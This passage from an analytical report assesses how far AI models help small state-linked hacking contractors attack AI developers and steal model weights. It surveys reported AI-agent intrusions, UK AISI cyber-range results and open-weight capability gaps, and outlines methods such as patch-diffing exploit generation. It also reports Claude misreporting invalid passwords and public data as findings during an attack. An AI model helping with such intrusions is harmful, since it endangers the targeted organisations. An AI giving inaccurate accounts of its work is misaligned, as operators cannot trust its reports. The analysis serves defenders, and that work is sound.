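A well-run AI company would still not be an easy victim. Hardware security keys would defeat much of the password phishing that i-Soon relied on, and an administrator can block automatic email forwarding to outside addresses. The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, or giving each team only the information it needs. A contractor that broke into one mailbox would then find only part of a technique. It might have to break into several teams' mail, and its customer would need engineers who could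 tell which of the many ideas in those messages had worked.

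## How much does AI raise what a small contractor can do?

AI can let a hacking contractor's existing staff attack more targets or carry out attacks they previously lacked the skills for. More attacks are a serious problem for the many organisations with weak defences, but they matter less to the few hardened developers, where a hundred poor attempts will probably fail for the same reason as one. So far, the evidence from real attacks is mostly of AI increasing the number of attacks, while the best evidence of new skills comes from tests of AI models.

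### More attacks with the same skills

In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. According to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, TeamT5 could not always identify the model used, but Chinese hackers generally like DeepSeek's models because they are cheap to run and have weak safeguards against hacking. Much of the work was ordinary. One group, Teleboyi, used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Another, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploit code.

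AI's effect may be smaller than the doubling suggests. The groups' customers may have ordered more attacks over the same period, and TeamT5 can count only detected attacks. The finding also covers state-affiliated groups in general, so it doesn't show how much contractors gained.

CyCraft, another Taiwanese security firm, found more direct evidence about contractors on a public shared drive, which held thousands of screenshots from a start-up of about ten people that developed hacking tools. The start-up charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its software and sold it to at least four hacking groups, each running its own campaigns. One group's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

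Any improvement that AI makes to a product like this reaches all the supplier's customers. But hacking groups were already sharing ShadowPad and other malware before AI models could write useful code, so the fact that a small firm has several customers isn't by itself a sign of AI's influence.

In autumn 2026, a China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 attacked hundreds of organisations with ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents built for testing networks' defences. Most of the attacks failed, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack*. In one part of the campaign, the agents made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that all of these attempts failed,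 mostly because the accounts locked automatically.

The group did far better with digital keys stolen from ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. The agents used four of the keys to sign in to customers' cloud accounts more than 200 times in under four minutes. The security firm Huntress found that the attackers tried almost 1,000 customers' accounts and got into more than 300. It isn't clear how they stole the keys, so AI may not have helped with the hardest step. If an AI developer gave such a supplier broad access, attackers could get past the developer's first defences before the supplier noticed anything.

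### How much of an attack can AI agents do?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations that September. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

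Claude also sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. A firm with only a few capable intruders might struggle to do this. On a well-monitored network, an agent that acts on a false result could also expose the operation.

Some outside researchers doubted how much the case proved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces of the attack that other defenders could search for. The hackers relied mainly on common open-source tools, which existing defences may already detect. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures how much of the work Claude did rather than how difficult that work was, and the decisions left to humans may have needed most of the skill. Still, Anthropic could observe the group's use of Claude directly, so its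 account of how the work was divided deserves some weight.

A later attack on Taiwan's government seems to have needed even less human help. According to an investigation by the Israeli security company Dream, summarised in *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records over four days in July 2026. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-agent intrusion but named no culprit. As with i-Soon, the known haul was accounts and records, so the attack was fast but not especially deep.

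In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not yet seen hackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google described two China-linked espionage groups that were still experimenting. One had tried to build an automated hacking system with Google's Gemini before Google disabled the group's assets. The other used American models to write exploit scripts and phishing messages and to fix errors.

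By November Google had found a system called exploit_agent that could turn a new software fix into an attack without human help. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a fix, looked for the flaw that the fix had removed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the configuration file contained comments in Russian and that the operator seemed interested in French websites, so the case is weak evidence of what Chinese contractors do today. But similar software would be valuable to a firm like i-Soon, which relied on others for its exploits.

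### Attacks that were out of reach before

The public record has few clear cases of a Chinese contractor using AI to do something it could not have done otherwise. CyCraft's screenshots may include one. A company that sells hacking software was involved in an attack on a Western think tank. After obtaining an employee's Signal message database from a compromised computer, the company used ChatGPT to help build a module to decrypt the messages. The company's staff may have lacked the knowledge to write the module without ChatGPT, or it may only have saved them time.

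TeamT5 describes a group, Slime22, that used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. That is closer to what a thief would have to do after getting a foothold at an AI developer. But the hackers had already broken in, and they were able to set up a standard penetration-testing system for Claude to use. It is hard to tell whether they would have failed without Claude.

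AI that finds new flaws could make a bigger difference to a firm with no exploit developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of an OpenAI model on current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server.

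A small contractor with unrestricted access to a model like Astra might therefore be able to develop many of the exploits it would otherwise have to buy. However, Astra failed every task in Irregular's hardest category. One of its exploits, for a common browser, worked only because the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

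OpenAI also restricts what outside users can do with Astra, with stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests for forbidden hacking help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. These figures come from OpenAI's own test, but they suggest that a contractor would get less help from Astra than Irregular did.

Real attacks so far rely more on known flaws than on zero-days. Google says that language models are especially effective against flaws with a published fix, because the attacker can study a small set of materials, such as the old and new code. Finding a zero-day requires a much broader search. According to NTN24, Google counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. One unusual month doesn't establish a trend, and the count doesn't separate the flaws that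 AI found from the rest.

### What the simulated attacks measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs some of the most useful public experiments. In its simulation "The Last Ones", a model must complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, starting with access to the network and ending with full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI reported 6 successes in 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

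AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy. It represents a company doing sensitive research and has separate office, management and research domains, a dedicated computer for administrators, and automatic protection against malware. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no planted route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did.

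| Model | Simulation | Reported in 2026 | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | April | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
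| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 12 of 12 |

A GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's simulated network typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Even a small contractor could afford dozens of runs, since i-Soon allegedly charged at least $10,000 for one mailbox, enough to cover more than 50. However, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't ask OpenAI to do.

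### Models that a contractor can run itself

Open-weight models are the obvious alternative because anyone can download them, remove their safeguards and run them where the developer can't monitor them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It concludes that the open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

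The size of the gap depends on the task. On short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2 roughly matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulation in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was longer than the headline range. Long attacks matter more for weight theft, but AISI considers its simulations weaker evidence than the short tests because it has fewer of them.

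If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects one in 2027. AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026. Distillation might help them do so.

Cost may still slow contractors down. AISI estimates that a long simulation run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their makers' advertised prices. Yet Google calls the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for hackers, and researchers told Bloomberg that Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, was probably too expensive for them to run. The advertised prices are also for using a model on a provider's computers, where the provider could notice an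 attack. A firm that wants to work privately has to buy, rent or steal hardware. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, the China-linked group that stole emails from research bodies, ran its own model in victims' cloud accounts.

### Why a developer is harder than a test network

Zero Energy had no human or AI defenders who could investigate an alert, block an account or disconnect a machine. A hardened developer would have defenders who could do all three. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest fixes. The NCSC said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into "any hardened organisation", or that a model could evade a capable security team.

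A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, though they had no passwords, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often a model would get through a developer's outer defences.

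The goal was also much easier than stealing weights, because the models only had to take administrative control of a group of Windows computers. An attacker who controlled a developer's Windows network could probably read many researchers' email. To steal the weights, the attacker would still have to reach the isolated machines that hold them, which usually run Linux, and get a terabyte of data out.

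In other ways, the results may understate the threat. AISI treats them as the minimum the models can do, since a larger budget or a human expert could improve them. The NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An AI company whose office network is no more secure than an ordinary company's should assume that a contractor with such a model could move through it.

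### What defenders gain

Defenders can use AI too, and frontier developers are better placed than most to do so. They have their strongest models before anyone outside does, and can test their own networks without safeguards getting in the way. AISI describes the time that open-weight models lag behind the best closed models as a period in which defenders with access to the closed models can prepare. A developer could spend those months finding the flaws that a contractor's weaker model would find later, but this only helps if the developer also fixes them.

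AI-assisted searches also get flaws fixed. Irregular is telling the products' makers about the zero-days that Astra found. Each fix protects customers who install it quickly, but a system like exploit_agent can sometimes use the fix to work out how to attack those who don't. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, but some companies still take weeks. Bad AI output also wastes defenders' time. After fixes for two flaws in PHP, a common web programming language, came out in October 2026, people published hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work, and security teams had to check them.

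Today's attacking agents are fairly easy to detect. Google says that they sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces, and it has released detection rules for ARTEX to its security customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. But detection has to be automatic, because Storm-0940 sometimes gained high-level access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. A team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late. The British government is testing frontier models for its own defence, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

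A target's own use of AI also gives hackers new ways in. North Korean hackers altered Claude Code's settings in victims' software projects so that opening the tool installed malware. AI developers write much of their software with such tools, so they need to protect the tools' settings as carefully as their code.

### Which stages of a weight theft does AI change?

AI helps most in the early stages of a theft and least with copying the weights out. The table gives a rough judgement of how much current models help a small contractor.

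| Stage | Help from AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a foothold | Large | Faster scanning, better phishing messages, and quick exploits for known flaws |
| Gaining wider access | Large where monitoring is weak | Models now do this in simulations and some real networks |
| Reaching isolated machines | Unclear, probably small | Models may find useful flaws, but no public test covers defences like these |
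| Copying out the weights | Almost none | A hardware limit applies however clever the attacker is |
| Staying hidden for months | Small so far | Current agents are noisy |
| Placing or recruiting an insider | Some | AI can improve applications and messages, but it can't give someone access or replace years of trust |

The rating for staying hidden could change soonest. GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but barely better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's evasion tests, Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and Sol 51 percent. But Google expects future systems to be stealthier, and it expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report.

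RAND gives a contractor low odds of getting its own candidate hired by the target. AI could probably improve those odds, since North Korean IT workers already use it to write their résumés and sound convincing in interviews. But a new employee at a hardened developer would still have only the access that the job requires.

AI help with the early, easier steps of a theft can still leave a contractor unlikely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose a theft has five independent steps, and a contractor has a 60 percent chance of success at each of three steps and a 20 percent chance at each of the other two. Its overall chance is about 0.9 percent. If AI raised its chance at each of the three easier steps to 90 percent, the overall chance would more than triple, but only to about 2.9 percent. A contractor that could easily retry each step would do better, but the two hard steps would still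 limit it until AI or the state helped with those too.

Algorithmic insights lack some of this protection. AI models can quickly sort and summarise stolen email and documents, work that apparently overwhelmed the analysts at i-Soon and its customers. A small firm that has already broken into a few researchers' mailboxes may gain more from this than from any help AI can give it in stealing the weights.

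AISI plans to isolate the networks from each other more strongly in the next version of Zero Energy, and to test models that start outside the network as well as inside it. If models still succeed in that version, AI's contribution to reaching isolated machines would look considerably larger.
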